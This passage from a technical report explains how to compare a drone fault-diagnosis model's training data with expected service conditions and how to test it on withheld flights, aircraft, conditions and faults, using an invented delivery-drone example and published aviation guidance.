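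None of these studies trains a model on faults from a trial and then tests it on faults that arose in service. The Singapore team trained on simulated data and tested on trial data. The two propeller studies of 2026 trained and tested on different parts of the same trial. De Silva and colleagues came closest to service conditions by using natural failures from separate flights, but those were still test flights. None of the drone studies used a second real aircraft or a different payload, so they did not measure the effects of an older motor or a winter delivery load.

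The size of the loss in service is therefore unknown. It could be smaller than 40 points, because a developer may have real faulty flights to train on and not only a simulator. It could also be larger, because the Singapore test included no faults outside the model's list and no change in the fault mix. The UAV-SEAD logs cover both development and later operation, so they could support a first test of how performance changes between the two, though only for fault detection.

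## Comparing the training data with the expected service

A developer cannot wait for service data before releasing an aircraft, but can compare the trial with the expected service to find what the trial left out. The comparison has five steps and relies mostly on records and on people who know the aircraft. It can begin before anyone has trained a model. The example is again the delivery drone bound for a cold, wet coast, and all its figures are invented.

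### Step 1: operating conditions in measurable ranges

The developer describes each condition as a range of values that the aircraft or a nearby weather station records, so that anyone can check a flight log against it. For example, the developer writes "5 to 25 °C with a mean wind below 6 metres a second" instead of "mild weather". Besides weather, the conditions should include air density, the weight and position of the payload, hours on the motors and charge cycles on the battery.

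*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ground vehicle's camera system that has to recognise stop signs. Its list of conditions has four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. It describes the levels of rain and fog with words such as "low" and "high". A drone developer would do better to use numbers, because two people may classify the same drizzle differently.

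The delivery drone's developer starts with four weather conditions:

| Condition | Definition | Expected share of service hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Below 5 °C, whatever the wind or rain | 20% |
| Wet | 5 °C or above, with rain or drizzle | 15% |
| Windy | 5 °C or above, dry, mean wind of at least 6 metres a second | 25% |
| Calm and warm | All remaining hours | 40% |

Each hour belongs to exactly one condition. The shares come from several years of local weather records, limited to the times of day when the operator plans to fly. Wind speeds need correcting for height because weather stations usually measure them 10 metres above the ground. A common rule of thumb for open country is that wind speed rises with the seventh root of height, so it is about 39 per cent higher at 100 metres than at 10. An hour when the station records 4.5 metres a second would therefore count as windy for a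 drone at 100 metres.

A broad condition such as "cold" covers both a flight through sleet in a gale and one on a still, frosty morning. Finer ranges would separate them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The six features in the stop-sign example produce 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Paterson and colleagues ask for samples of every viable combination, which requires many photographs for stop signs and would require far too many flights for a drone. A workable compromise for a drone is to keep the broad conditions and add the few combinations that experienced pilots consider most dangerous, such as sleet with strong gusts.

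### Step 2: a list of possible faults

Engineers usually begin with a failure modes and effects analysis. They take one part at a time and write down what it does, how it could stop doing it, what might cause that, and what would happen to the rest of the aircraft. Each way of going wrong is a failure mode. For a single part, most failure modes are faults in the sense used here. Part of the worksheet for the delivery drone's airspeed tube might look like this:

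| Failure mode | Possible cause | Airspeed reading | Effect on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet blocked, drain open | Ice, insects | Falls towards zero | Autopilot speeds up |
| Inlet and drain both blocked | Ice | Rises in a climb, falls in a descent | Autopilot slows down in a climb and may stall the wing |
| Water in the hose | Rain | Jumps or lags | Speed wanders |
| Leaking hose | Age, poor fitting | Too low | Aircraft flies faster than intended |

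The column for the reading is the most useful one for diagnosis, because it shows which faults need separate labels.

An analysis of single parts can overlook faults that occur together. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, assume that engineers also look for common-cause failures, in which one cause affects several parts. On a freezing night, ice could form in the airspeed tube and on the propeller, and a trial that introduced one fault at a time would contain no example of both faults together.

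The analysis also depends on what the engineers can imagine, so accident and maintenance records help to fill the gaps. For example, a part-by-part worksheet could easily miss the case where a police drone's arm folds because nobody locked it, since every part may have been sound before take-off. Accident investigators had described this fault by 2022. Maintenance records are better for small defects, such as chipped blades and rough bearings, that a technician found before they caused an accident.

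Similar fleets are another source, but which similarities matter depends on the fault. For worn motors, the most informative fleet has the same motors and comparable loads. For a blocked airspeed tube, a different aircraft on another cold coast may be more informative than the same aircraft in a desert.

### Step 3: the fault mix as ranges

The developer next estimates how often each fault will occur. A single figure would suggest more knowledge than anyone has before release, so each estimate needs a range and a source. For the delivery drone, the estimates per 1,000 flight hours are:

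| Fault | Best estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller damage | 2 | 1 to 4 | Replacement records from a similar fleet |
| Motor fault | 3 | 2 to 5 | Manufacturer's endurance tests |
| Blocked airspeed tube | 5 | 1 to 10 | Judgement of two engineers, using local weather records |

The best estimates give a fault mix of 20, 30 and 50 per cent, but at the extremes of the ranges, blocked tubes could make up between 10 and 77 per cent of the three faults. If the model keeps its trial recall of 98, 90 and 60 per cent for the three faults, its overall score in service could be between 68 and 90 per cent.

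Most of that uncertainty comes from the tube's rate, so the developer should improve that estimate first. If the propeller and motor rates equal their best estimates, the tube's range alone moves the score between 71 and 88 per cent. The developer could inexpensively mount a few tubes on a mast near the operator's base and record how often they freeze through the winter. The airflow would differ from flight, but a season of measurements would still give a better estimate than two opinions.

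The source of an estimate matters because each kind of record has its own bias. For example, accident reports miss small faults, while maintenance records can include healthy parts that a technician replaced because they suspected a fault. An assessor who knows the source can judge which way the estimate is likely to be wrong, and the developer knows which figure to replace when better data become available.

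### Step 4: faults against conditions

The fourth step is to make a table with faults in rows and conditions in columns, and count the independent trial flights in each cell. The delivery drone's trial had 60 flights with a fault, 45 in calm, warm air and 15 in wind. In the table below, the first number in each cell counts the trial flights. The number in brackets is how many of every 100 service faults the developer expects in that cell, based on the best estimates and on when each fault tends to occur.

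| Fault | Calm and warm | Windy | Cold | Wet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller damage | 33 (6) | 9 (8) | 0 (3) | 0 (3) | 42 (20) |
| Motor fault | 9 (12) | 6 (8) | 0 (6) | 0 (4) | 15 (30) |
| Blocked airspeed tube | 3 (2) | 0 (3) | 0 (27) | 0 (18) | 3 (50) |
| **All three** | **45 (20)** | **15 (19)** | **0 (36)** | **0 (25)** | **60 (100)** |

Cold and wet weather together account for 35 per cent of service hours, and no fault flight took place in either. A high test score does not show that the diagnosis works in these conditions, because the test data come from the same 60 flights.

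The gap is larger when measured in faults. The empty cells contain 64 of every 100 expected faults, since ice and rain cause most blocked tubes. Even if a model made no mistakes in the trial, that result would be evidence of its accuracy on only 36 of those 100 faults.

None of the windy flights had a blocked tube, even though windy conditions account for 25 per cent of both the flights and the service hours. Row and column totals can hide an empty cell like this, so the developer has to count each cell separately. The list from step 2 also includes ice on the propeller, which would add a row with no flights and, so far, no estimate.

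The table counts flights rather than windows because windows from one flight are not independent, but separate flights can also be closely related. If the testers flew all 33 propeller flights in two days with one cut blade, those flights provide less evidence than 33 flights spread over more days and blades would. The developer should note next to each count how many days, aircraft and separately made faults it covers.

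### Step 5: collect, simulate or exclude

Every gap then needs a decision, which should start with the cells that have the most expected faults and the worst consequences. For the delivery drone, the most urgent cell is the blocked tube in cold weather, which accounts for 27 of every 100 expected faults and can lead to a stall.

Collecting data is the most convincing option when the flight is safe enough. Testers could fly the drone on a cold day with two airspeed tubes, one heated and one deliberately blocked. The autopilot would use the heated tube's reading while the recorder stored the false reading from the other. This would show how the blocked tube responds to height and temperature, but not how the drone's speed changes when the autopilot acts on a false reading. A few flights at a safe height, with a pilot ready to take over, could record that change.

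Simulation is most credible when the physics is well understood. A short equation gives the pressure in a sealed tube, and a few real flights can confirm the result. The effect of gusts on a drone with a damaged propeller is much harder to simulate, as the Singapore team's outdoor test suggests. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. Adding synthetic data is reasonable for training, but a developer should list simulated flights separately in the table so that an assessor doesn't mistake them for real ones.

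**Excluding a condition** means that the drone will not fly in it. If the developer excludes cold and wet weather, the operator loses 35 per cent of its planned hours but avoids 61 of every 100 expected faults. The remaining 39 are 14 damaged propellers, 20 motor faults and 5 blocked tubes, so the mix of faults changes too. Calculated with the recall figures from the trials, the expected overall score rises from 77 to 89 per cent without any change to the model.

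An exclusion works only if the drone can detect when it reaches the limit. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that an autonomous system detects the boundary of its operating domain, handles crossing it and keeps the risk low outside it. A drone that leaves base at 7 °C may fly into freezing air halfway through a delivery, and it needs a safe response that does not depend on a diagnosis model that was not trained on data from freezing conditions.

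### Two statistical comparisons

The table covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. Two statistical methods compare the sensor data directly and can reveal differences missing from the table. Both need some flights from the new setting, so the developer sends a healthy drone to the coast for a few weeks before release.

The **maximum mean discrepancy**, or MMD, measures whether flights from two groups resemble each other less than flights within the same group. The calculation starts with a similarity score for any two flights. With one measurement per flight, such as the average rotor speed, a common choice is:

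k(a, b) = exp[−(a − b)² / (2σ²)]

The score is 1 when the measurements are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and analysts often use the median distance between flights. The squared discrepancy is then:

MMD² = (average k within the trial) + (average k within service) − 2 × (average k between trial and service)

Suppose two trial flights have average rotor speeds of 5,000 and 5,050 revolutions a minute, and two winter flights have 4,800 and 4,850. Within each group the speeds differ by 50, which gives a similarity of 0.88 when σ is 100. Between the groups they differ by 150 to 250, and the average similarity is 0.16. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.88 + 0.88 − 2 × 0.16, or about 1.45. If both groups came from the same distribution, it would be close to zero on average.

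Chance alone can produce a large discrepancy, so the next stage is a permutation test. A program pools all the flights, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the discrepancy, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the random splits produce a discrepancy at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Four flights are too few for this because they can be divided into pairs in only three ways. With ten flights from each setting, there are 184,756 ways to choose the first group. The program has to assign whole flights to the groups, because assigning single windows separately would make almost any difference look significant.

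With real data, each flight produces dozens of measurements. The developer first puts them on a common scale so that rotor speeds in the thousands don't outweigh small vibration readings. The result depends on which measurements are included, and because it is a single number, it can show that winter flights differ from spring flights but not how.

The **trial-or-service classifier** is better for locating the difference. The developer labels each healthy flight by where it came from and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart:

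1. Take equal numbers of flights from the trial and from the coast, say 20 of each.
2. Train the classifier on half the flights from each group.
3. Ask it to assign the other 20 flights to a group, with one answer per flight.
4. Compare its score with guessing, which would get about 10 right.
5. Find out which measurements it relied on.

Random guessing would produce 15 or more correct answers only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score of 15 is good evidence of a difference. If the classifier relied on rotor speed, colder air may be the reason. If it relied on vibration, someone should check the propellers and sensor mounts.

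The classifier will use any input that helps separate the two datasets, including the date, the coordinates or a new logging rate. The developer should therefore give it only the inputs that the diagnosis model uses. Even then, some of the differences it finds will not affect diagnosis. A low score does not prove that the datasets are alike, because the classifier may be too simple or the flights too few.

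When only the conditions have shifted, its probabilities can also be used to reweight the trial flights. Suppose it gives one trial flight an 80 per cent probability of coming from the coast. If the two groups are the same size, flights like that are 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as common in service as in the trial, so the developer can count that flight four times when calculating a test score. This improves the estimate for conditions that were rare in the trial. Conditions that never occurred in the trial have no flights to count, so reweighting cannot fill the cold and wet columns.

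### Why matching healthy flights is not enough

Before release, engineers can record healthy flights in a new climate fairly easily, but faulty flights are mostly hard to record because natural faults are rare and flying a damaged drone in a winter gale is dangerous. Both statistical comparisons therefore use mainly healthy data. They compare p(x|healthy) in the two settings, but diagnosis also depends on p(x|fault).

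Healthy flights in service can match those in the training data even when the faults do not. While the airspeed tube is clear, the drone's airspeed readings on a dry winter day may look exactly as they did in spring, and both methods would report a match. But if the trial simulated a blocked tube by holding the reading constant in software instead of using real ice, the model would have learned the wrong signature, and no number of healthy flights could reveal the error. The Singapore team had a similar difficulty outdoors, where adapting the networks to a healthy flight did not make them reliable on broken propellers.

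A mismatch is more informative than a match. If healthy rotors turn 4 per cent slower on the coast, the rotors of a damaged drone will probably slow down too, and the developer knows that the training data need cold flights. If the data match, the sensible next step is to seed a few of the safer faults at the new site. Two or three flights in cold air with a slightly cut propeller would directly test whether the signature of that fault has changed, but they would not test the signatures of tube or motor faults.

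### What current guidance asks of the data

Several guidance documents ask for representative data, but they leave the developer to decide how close the match must be. The most detailed on this point is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the method that Paterson and colleagues describe. It sets out how to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AMLAS asks for four properties in the data:

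- **Relevance** is how well the data represent the operating environment and the system itself. For a drone, this includes the sensors, their mounts and the logging rate.
- **Completeness** is whether every condition identified as important appears in the samples for every class, which corresponds to having no empty cells in step 4.
- **Accuracy** concerns errors from collection, processing and labelling, such as the wrong start time for a fault.
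- **Balance** is whether each class has enough samples to meet the safety requirements.

Balanced training data can still differ from the mix of faults expected in service. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues require equal numbers of every road sign. For the delivery drone, that would mean 20 flights for each of the three faults. Equal numbers help a model learn the less common faults, but the service mix is 20, 30 and 50 per cent. The developer would therefore still have to correct the model's probabilities and reweight its overall score.

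The example also shows how developers respond when data fall short. The images come from Germany but the car will drive in the United Kingdom, so the developers remove signs that don't exist there. They accept a different camera because it has comparable performance and the same resolution. They also merge rare wildlife warnings into one class. A drone developer should be cautious about accepting a different sensor, because vibration readings depend on how it is mounted as well as on its specification, and about merging classes, because this would hide differences such as the one between the two kinds of blocked tube.

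Paterson and colleagues set the stop-sign model a target mean average precision (a combined measure of missed, false and misplaced detections) of at least 0.90. They require only that the images be "sufficiently representative", and the developer has to write a report justifying the data requirements. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Sufficiency of training data* uses the same phrase and also gives no number.

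SACE covers the whole autonomous system. Its current version, 1.1, dates from July 2026 and mainly changes the verification stage. Hawkins and colleagues want the developer to define and validate the operating domain, then argue with evidence that the definition is good enough to support safe operation. They leave machine-learning components to AMLAS. SACE therefore gives no data threshold, and AMLAS leaves that decision to the developer.

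The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for engineers, researchers and regulators, takes a similar approach in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. One objective is that the system tolerates inputs inconsistent with its training data, which is useful for a drone because some mismatch is unavoidable. Users of the document have to explain and justify how they interpret words such as "appropriate" or "suitable". The club's working group says that the objectives are based more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use".

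The Military Aviation Authority regulates military drones in the United Kingdom. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) is a two-page notice that keeps existing safety principles in place until suitable standards for artificial intelligence exist. If a developer cannot show compliance because such standards are lacking, the safety case relies on evidence from rigorous trials, testing and evaluation. The notice sets no criterion for how well those trials must represent service. This is a serious gap, because a rigorous trial in weather unlike that expected in service could satisfy its wording.

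### European rules and the joint standard

Europe is still preparing its civil rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on trustworthy artificial intelligence, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments had closed in March and EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work list manufacturers of uncrewed aircraft among those affected.

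The first proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. A fault monitor that advises a remote pilot seems to fit. A drone that diagnoses itself and lands unaided is closer to what EASA calls Level 3, or advanced automation. EASA (2026) extended its draft technical guidance to Level 3 in June and took comments until 12 August.

The rules are unfinished, but in a paper for aviation directors in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected and labelled their datasets and whether the data are representative. The paper does not define an acceptable answer. EASA also managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, which studied practical methods for assessing whether data are complete and representative.

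The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of Europe's EUROCAE and SAE International has been working since 2019 on aviation standards for artificial intelligence, including a document on machine learning called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases has a target of June 2027, so worked examples may arrive later than the standard.

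For now, neither the EASA proposal nor the joint standard provides a binding threshold, so the developer has to set one. It should do so before seeing the test results, or it may be tempted to choose a limit that the existing data already meet. For the delivery drone, one possible rule is that no cell with at least 5 of every 100 expected faults may be empty unless the developer excludes the condition. Three cells fail this rule: motor faults in cold weather, blocked tubes in cold weather and blocked tubes in wet weather. Four smaller cells, which together contain 13 of every 100 expected faults, would pass with no flights. An assessor might reasonably object and ask for a limit of 3, which all four would fail.

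### When nobody knows the service profile

A developer could object that the comparison rests on guesses, because nobody knows the service profile before service begins. The operator may win a contract in another region, the winter may be unusually harsh, and a new aircraft has no fault history. A detailed table could then make weak estimates look more reliable than they are.

The objection is weaker for weather than for faults, because many places have decades of weather records and the operator decides where and when to fly. Even a wide range of estimates can be enough for a decision. Suppose cold weather could take up 10 to 30 per cent of the delivery drone's hours and wet weather 10 to 20 per cent. Between 20 and 50 per cent of its hours would then be in conditions with no fault flights. The developer would need to add flights in cold and wet weather, or exclude those conditions, whichever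 figure in that range was correct.

If a decision depends on where in the range the true value falls, the developer can plan for the less favourable end or pay for a better estimate. If the operator moves to another region, the developer can see which entries in the table have changed and repeat the comparison. Without a written profile, nobody could tell whether the developer had prepared for the conditions in the new region.

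The objection is much stronger for fault rates. A new design may have a weakness that no similar fleet shares, and maintenance practice can change a rate within weeks, as a new police checklist for folding arms may do. Even a wide range can miss the true value if the people who chose it had the wrong mechanism in mind. The comparison also won't reveal a fault that is missing from the list, because the table has no row for it and so no empty cell to notice.

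## Testing on withheld flights, conditions and faults

A table of faults against conditions shows where a trial has data. The developer has to test the model on data kept out of training to find out how well it works in those conditions and in others. The score depends heavily on which data is kept out.

### Why each flight must stay whole

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for UAV Propeller Fault Detection based on a Hybrid Data*, trained a classifier on simulated quadcopter flights. This early Singapore model scored above 99 per cent in simulation but 76.3 per cent in real flight, and the tests in between help to explain the drop. The model had to recognise 16 conditions, one for each combination of healthy and damaged propellers. Each window of data held 100 readings over five seconds and started one reading after the previous window, so neighbouring windows shared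 99 readings. The team trained the model on 80 per cent of the windows and tested it on the rest, where it was 99.97 per cent accurate.

If the team assigned windows to the training and test sets at random, as is common, 96 per cent of the test windows had an immediate neighbour in the training set with the same label. A program that copied the label of the most similar training window would probably have scored almost as well as the classifier, without learning anything about propellers. The classifier's accuracy was only 85.66 per cent when the simulated drone flew a different route.

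The remedy is to assign whole flights to training or testing before cutting them into windows. Leaving a gap between the training and test parts of one flight removes the shared readings, but both parts still have the same wind, battery, sensor mounting and damage.

Test data can also affect the model in less obvious ways. If the developer scales the readings by their average over all flights, the test flights influence the training inputs, so the average should come from the training flights alone. Choosing an alarm limit requires a third group of flights, separate from the training and test flights. If one chipped blade flew on ten flights, all ten belong in the same group. Otherwise, the test partly measures whether the model recognises that particular chip.

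### From withheld flights to withheld faults

Developers can withhold more than single flights. In each test below, the developer retrains the model without the withheld data, then tests it on that data. The tests run roughly from easy to hard, though a model may handle light drizzle better than a second aircraft with a loose sensor.

Testing on withheld flights imitates another day with the same fleet, with a mild shift in conditions such as wind, temperature and battery charge. If the developer withholds whole days, the test also exposes a model that has learned to recognise the day instead of the fault. Neither test can show the effect of anything that stayed constant throughout the trial. For example, if every flight used one drone in calm air, the withheld flights cannot show how the model performs on another drone or in wind.

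Withholding an aircraft adds a signature shift, because no two airframes are alike. Tong and colleagues flew a real drone whose weight was off-centre and whose motor 4 turned faster than its motor 1 in a hover. Their classifier scored below 50 per cent on real flights until they measured this imbalance and added it to the simulator. The result shows how much balance can matter, though two real drones of the same model should differ less than a simulator and a real drone. A developer with four drones can withhold each in turn and report the lowest score as well as the average. If all four are new, the test doesn't cover an old drone with worn bearings.

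Withholding a type of weather or a payload imitates a condition shift if the model's inputs show the new condition, and a signature shift if they do not. When Tong and colleagues made the simulated drone 30 per cent heavier, every rotor had to turn about 14 per cent faster (√1.3 ≈ 1.14), and the classifier's accuracy was 80.02 per cent. It often confused four healthy propellers with four damaged ones, since all the rotors speed up in both cases. The real drone was 35 per cent heavier than the simulated one used for training, so weight may also explain part of the loss of accuracy in real flight.

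The developer should withhold weather data from the end of the range rather than the middle. A model trained on flights in winds of 0 to 3 and 6 to 9 metres a second can interpolate at 4.5, but in service the aircraft may fly in winds of 12. A test in a withheld gale still doesn't establish how well the model will work in sleet, or in a gale with an off-centre payload.

Withholding one severity of a fault imitates a signature shift in which a familiar pattern becomes stronger or weaker. Suppose the trial includes blades with 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent missing. Withholding the 10 per cent cut makes a fairly easy test, because the training data include both smaller and larger cuts. Withholding the 5 per cent cut shows whether the model would detect damage early, and withholding the 20 per cent cut shows whether it recognises damage worse than any in its training. All these blades have clean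 cuts, so the tests cannot show how the model would diagnose a bent or cracked one.

The hardest test is usually to withhold a whole fault type from training, to imitate a fault the model has never seen. The developer counts how often the model rejects the case, diagnoses a different fault or reports a healthy aircraft, then repeats the test with each fault type left out in turn to get a range of results. But the testers knew about all these faults and could seed them safely. A fault nobody thought of might look much more like healthy flight.

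None of these tests reproduces a shift in the mix of faults, because the test plan fixes that mix. The developer has to account for the shift when scoring the results.

### A results table and how to read it

Suppose the delivery drone's developer has now flown it with the missing cold-weather faults, using real ice in the airspeed tube, and repeated the tests. The figures below are invented. Each test set has the original trial's fault mix of 70 per cent propeller damage, 25 per cent motor faults and 5 per cent blocked tubes.

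| Recall | Random windows | Withheld flights | Withheld aircraft | Withheld cold weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller damage | 99% | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Motor fault | 98% | 91% | 82% | 76% |
| Blocked airspeed tube | 98% | 85% | 80% | 40% |
| **All faults, trial mix** | **98.7%** | **94.2%** | **89.6%** | **84.0%** |

An assessor can largely ignore the random-window column. The score is 4.5 points lower on withheld flights, which is roughly how much the random-window score gained from testing on flights the model had already seen. It falls another 4.6 points on a withheld aircraft, probably because airframes differ.

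The bottom row declines gently because blocked tubes make up only a twentieth of each test set. Recall for blocked tubes is half as high in withheld cold weather as it is for a withheld aircraft. Of every 36 cold-weather faults, the developer expects 27 to be blocked tubes, 6 to be motor faults and 3 to be damaged propellers. In that mix, the model would correctly identify only about half of the faults: (27 × 40 + 6 × 76 + 3 × 90) / 36 = 50.2 per cent.

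Some of the fall in recall could occur because withholding the cold flights leaves fewer training examples. To check, the developer can instead remove the same number of milder-weather flights for each fault and repeat the withheld-flight test. If recall hardly changes, the cold itself is the more likely cause.

The 40 per cent figure is for a model trained without cold-weather data. Developers would normally train the released version on cold flights too, and test how well it works in the cold on a few others kept out of training. The lower figure is still a useful warning of how the model might perform in other untested conditions.

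### Recall for each fault in each condition

A model with excellent overall scores can still have a serious weakness. For the flights on a new route, Tong and colleagues also grouped the diagnoses into healthy and faulty. Precision, the share of fault reports that were correct, was 96.5 per cent, and recall was 99.8 per cent. However, 15 of the 16 conditions included a damaged propeller. If each condition supplied the same number of windows, a program that always reported a fault would have had a precision of 93.8 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. On the same assumption, the published figures imply that the classifier reported a fault in about half the healthy windows.

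For each condition, a useful test report gives the recall for each fault and the number of false alarms per flight hour. It should count faults instead of windows, or one long flight with an easy fault could outweigh several short flights with difficult ones. For the delivery drone, a fault might count as identified if the model diagnoses it correctly within five seconds and the diagnosis then stays the same.

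For severity, *Validation of Helicopter Gear Condition Indicators Using Seeded Fault Tests* (Dempsey and Brandon, 2013) cites a US Army handbook that defines detectability by the smallest fault signature a system can identify at a set false-alarm rate. The rate has to be fixed because almost any detector can find smaller faults if it raises more false alarms.

An operator that doesn't know the fault mix can still calculate a worst case. If fault k has recall r_k and makes up a share π_k of all faults, then:

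overall recall = π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + … + πₙrₙ

The shares are non-negative and add up to 1, so overall recall cannot be lower than the lowest recall for any fault type. For the model tested with cold weather withheld, this lower bound is 40 per cent, and overall recall would be that low only if every cold-weather fault were a blocked tube. Knowing the mix of faults even roughly gives a higher bound. If blocked tubes make up at most 80 per cent of these faults, overall recall is at least 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 76 = 47.2 per cent.

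This bound depends on the test covering every fault and on each fault having the same signature in service. Recall on an unseen fault could be zero. Each recall figure is also an estimate, and a very rough one if it is based on three flights. Empty cells have no estimate, so the lowest figure in the filled cells is not a bound if service includes the empty ones.

### Filling the missing cells

A climatic chamber can hold a drone at −10 °C in any season. A wind tunnel or a wall of fans can produce nearly the same gust for a healthy drone and a damaged one, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the wind from that of the fault. But in a closed room, downwash circulates back into the rotors, and a drone fixed to a stand vibrates differently from one in free flight. Dempsey and Brandon cite a study of damaged oil-cooler bearings from two Black Hawks, which are crewed helicopters. A measure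 calculated from vibration responded differently to the damage on a test stand than on the aircraft.

Maintenance teams can supply naturally worn parts. When a technician removes a rough-running motor, testers can fit it to another drone, fly it under supervision and then take it apart to identify the fault. The damage is real, but removing and refitting the motor may change its alignment, and the rest of the test drone may be newer than the motor's original aircraft. The sample is also selective, because technicians remove only parts with faults they notice.

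If there are too few worn parts, testers can wear out new ones. Dempsey and Brandon planned to do this with gears from the nose gearbox of the Apache, a crewed military helicopter. They examined vibration records and dismantled gears from helicopters that had developed damage in service, and identified the damage as progressive pitting of the teeth. They then planned to overload similar gears on a test rig until pits formed. They calculated statistically, from the fleet's data, that they would need at least nine tests. That number applies only to that gear and that vibration measure, but the same approach could work for drone motors. However, a bearing worn out in two days may have different damage from one that lasted two years.

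In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator supplies sensor readings to a real flight controller. The test can reveal timing errors, such as motor-speed data that arrive too slowly for the model. It provides no new physical evidence about faults, because the readings still come from the simulator's equations.

Simulation alone can produce data for any combination of flight condition and fault, so the developer needs to check it carefully. Tong and colleagues measured real normal, bent and cracked propellers on a test stand for about five minutes each, then trained a network that predicted thrust and torque with average errors between 0.6 and 4.3 per cent. The simulated flights were still unrealistic because the drone's balance was wrong. Brandl's doctoral thesis on a neural-network sensor for air data and attitude similarly reports higher uncertainty with flight data than with simulated data.

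Tests have a further weakness when the same people design the simulated faults for both training and testing. If they wrongly assume that an iced airspeed tube gives a constant reading, both datasets will contain that mistake, and the test cannot reveal it.

The developer has to check the simulator against real faulty flights that nobody used to build or adjust it. The developer reproduces the same fault and conditions in simulation, compares the simulated readings with the real ones, and tests the diagnosis model on the real flights. A few flights with a slightly cut blade in wind would support the simulation of that fault in similar wind, but not the simulation of ice.

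### SYSAI: a search for difficult conditions

Even a good simulator cannot run every combination of weather, payload and fault severity. SYSAI, a tool developed at NASA, chooses which combinations to run. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis of a DNN-based autonomous*, He, Yu and colleagues applied it to a system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. The system does not diagnose faults, but the researchers wanted to know how well it steers when the camera is faulty.

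The search works as follows:

1. SYSAI fits a statistical model to the results so far, such as how far the aircraft strayed at each combination of brightness and contrast.
2. It selects new settings that should improve the model most, and can concentrate on the boundary between safe and unsafe runs.
3. It runs the simulator with those settings.
4. It adds the result to the model and selects again.

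The network was sensitive to both brightness and contrast. The boundary between good and bad performance was curved, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would describe it poorly. Most failed runs ended with the aircraft veering left off the runway. In another experiment, He and colleagues represented dirt on the lens as a small black square. The square had little effect in most positions but could badly disrupt the steering if it covered part of the image near the horizon or the front wheel.

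A related experiment resembles a withheld-condition test. The researchers trained the network on images from nine in the morning. Its success rate stayed high until about one in the afternoon, then dropped sharply as the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway.

The steering network and the statistical model inside SYSAI are both learned, while the steering controller follows a fixed rule. The researchers defined the camera faults themselves, and the training and test images came from the flight simulator X-Plane. The search can therefore find a dangerous position for a black square, but it cannot show whether the square is a good substitute for an insect.

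A drone developer could use the same method to vary wind, payload and fault severity, and record whether each diagnosis is correct. The search might show that the model misses a 5 per cent blade cut once the wind exceeds a certain speed. The share of failed runs would not be a failure rate, because the search favours difficult settings. SYSAI keeps the number of runs very low, according to He and colleagues, but they don't report how many it needed.

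### NADIR: tests for false alarms

The NADIR project concerns faults in the air-data sensors of crewed airliners, which measure quantities such as airspeed and the angle of the oncoming air. Airbus and Delft University of Technology carried it out for EASA with European Union funding. EASA explains that one cause can affect several measurements in the same way, so comparing them does not reveal the error. For example, if two of three probes ice over similarly, their wrong readings agree, and a comparison may reject the correct reading.

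*Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* (Goupil, 2026) describes in four steps the tests for false alarms that Airbus set out in June 2026. The tests include no air-data faults, so the detector should never raise an alarm.

The tests begin with recordings of real flights near the stall, in sideslip and in air that differs markedly from the standard atmosphere. One test inserts a false position for a spoiler, a wing panel that reduces lift. The detector must not report an air-data fault in response. De Silva and colleagues' detector probably made a similar mistake when it attributed another sensor's malfunction to the one it was monitoring.

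Airbus next tests the detector on simulated manoeuvres, such as holding the control stick fully back for ten seconds at different weights, heights and speeds. Wind tests follow, including one in which the wind reaches 90 knots in 190 seconds and another with a 30-knot gust lasting five seconds. Airbus also reconstructed four wind profiles from events in airline service, including one in which a few seconds in cloud injured cabin crew. The last step is a very long, steady cruise, to check that the detector's calculations don't gradually drift.

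Reconstructing winds is a useful idea for drone developers, who could take similar gusts from an operator's logs and simulate them with and without a fault. Goupil acknowledges that the tests cannot cover every combination. The tests also measure only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would pass them all. The wider project also evaluates how well the proposed methods detect faults.

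NADIR does not require machine learning, since its four steps contain no learned part and the proposed detectors may use equations, data or both. Goupil notes that the tests may have to change with the type of detector. The developer of a learned detector should keep the test flights and wind profiles out of its training data.

### What helicopter regulators accept

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has guidance on seeded and natural faults for health and usage monitoring systems, which use vibration and other data to judge the condition of helicopter parts. The guidance concerns approval for "credit", which Walz (2012), in the FAA presentation *PHM Standards Panel 2012*, defines as approval for a monitoring application that adds to, replaces or intervenes in accepted maintenance practices or flight operations. With credit, an operator might be able to inspect a gearbox less often.

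The guidance is section MG-15 of the FAA's Advisory Circular 29-2C. According to Dempsey and Brandon, an applicant has to provide evidence that the algorithms are effective, including their acceptance limits, the tests used, and knowledge of how the part fails and how fast the damage grows. They list three acceptable sources of data:

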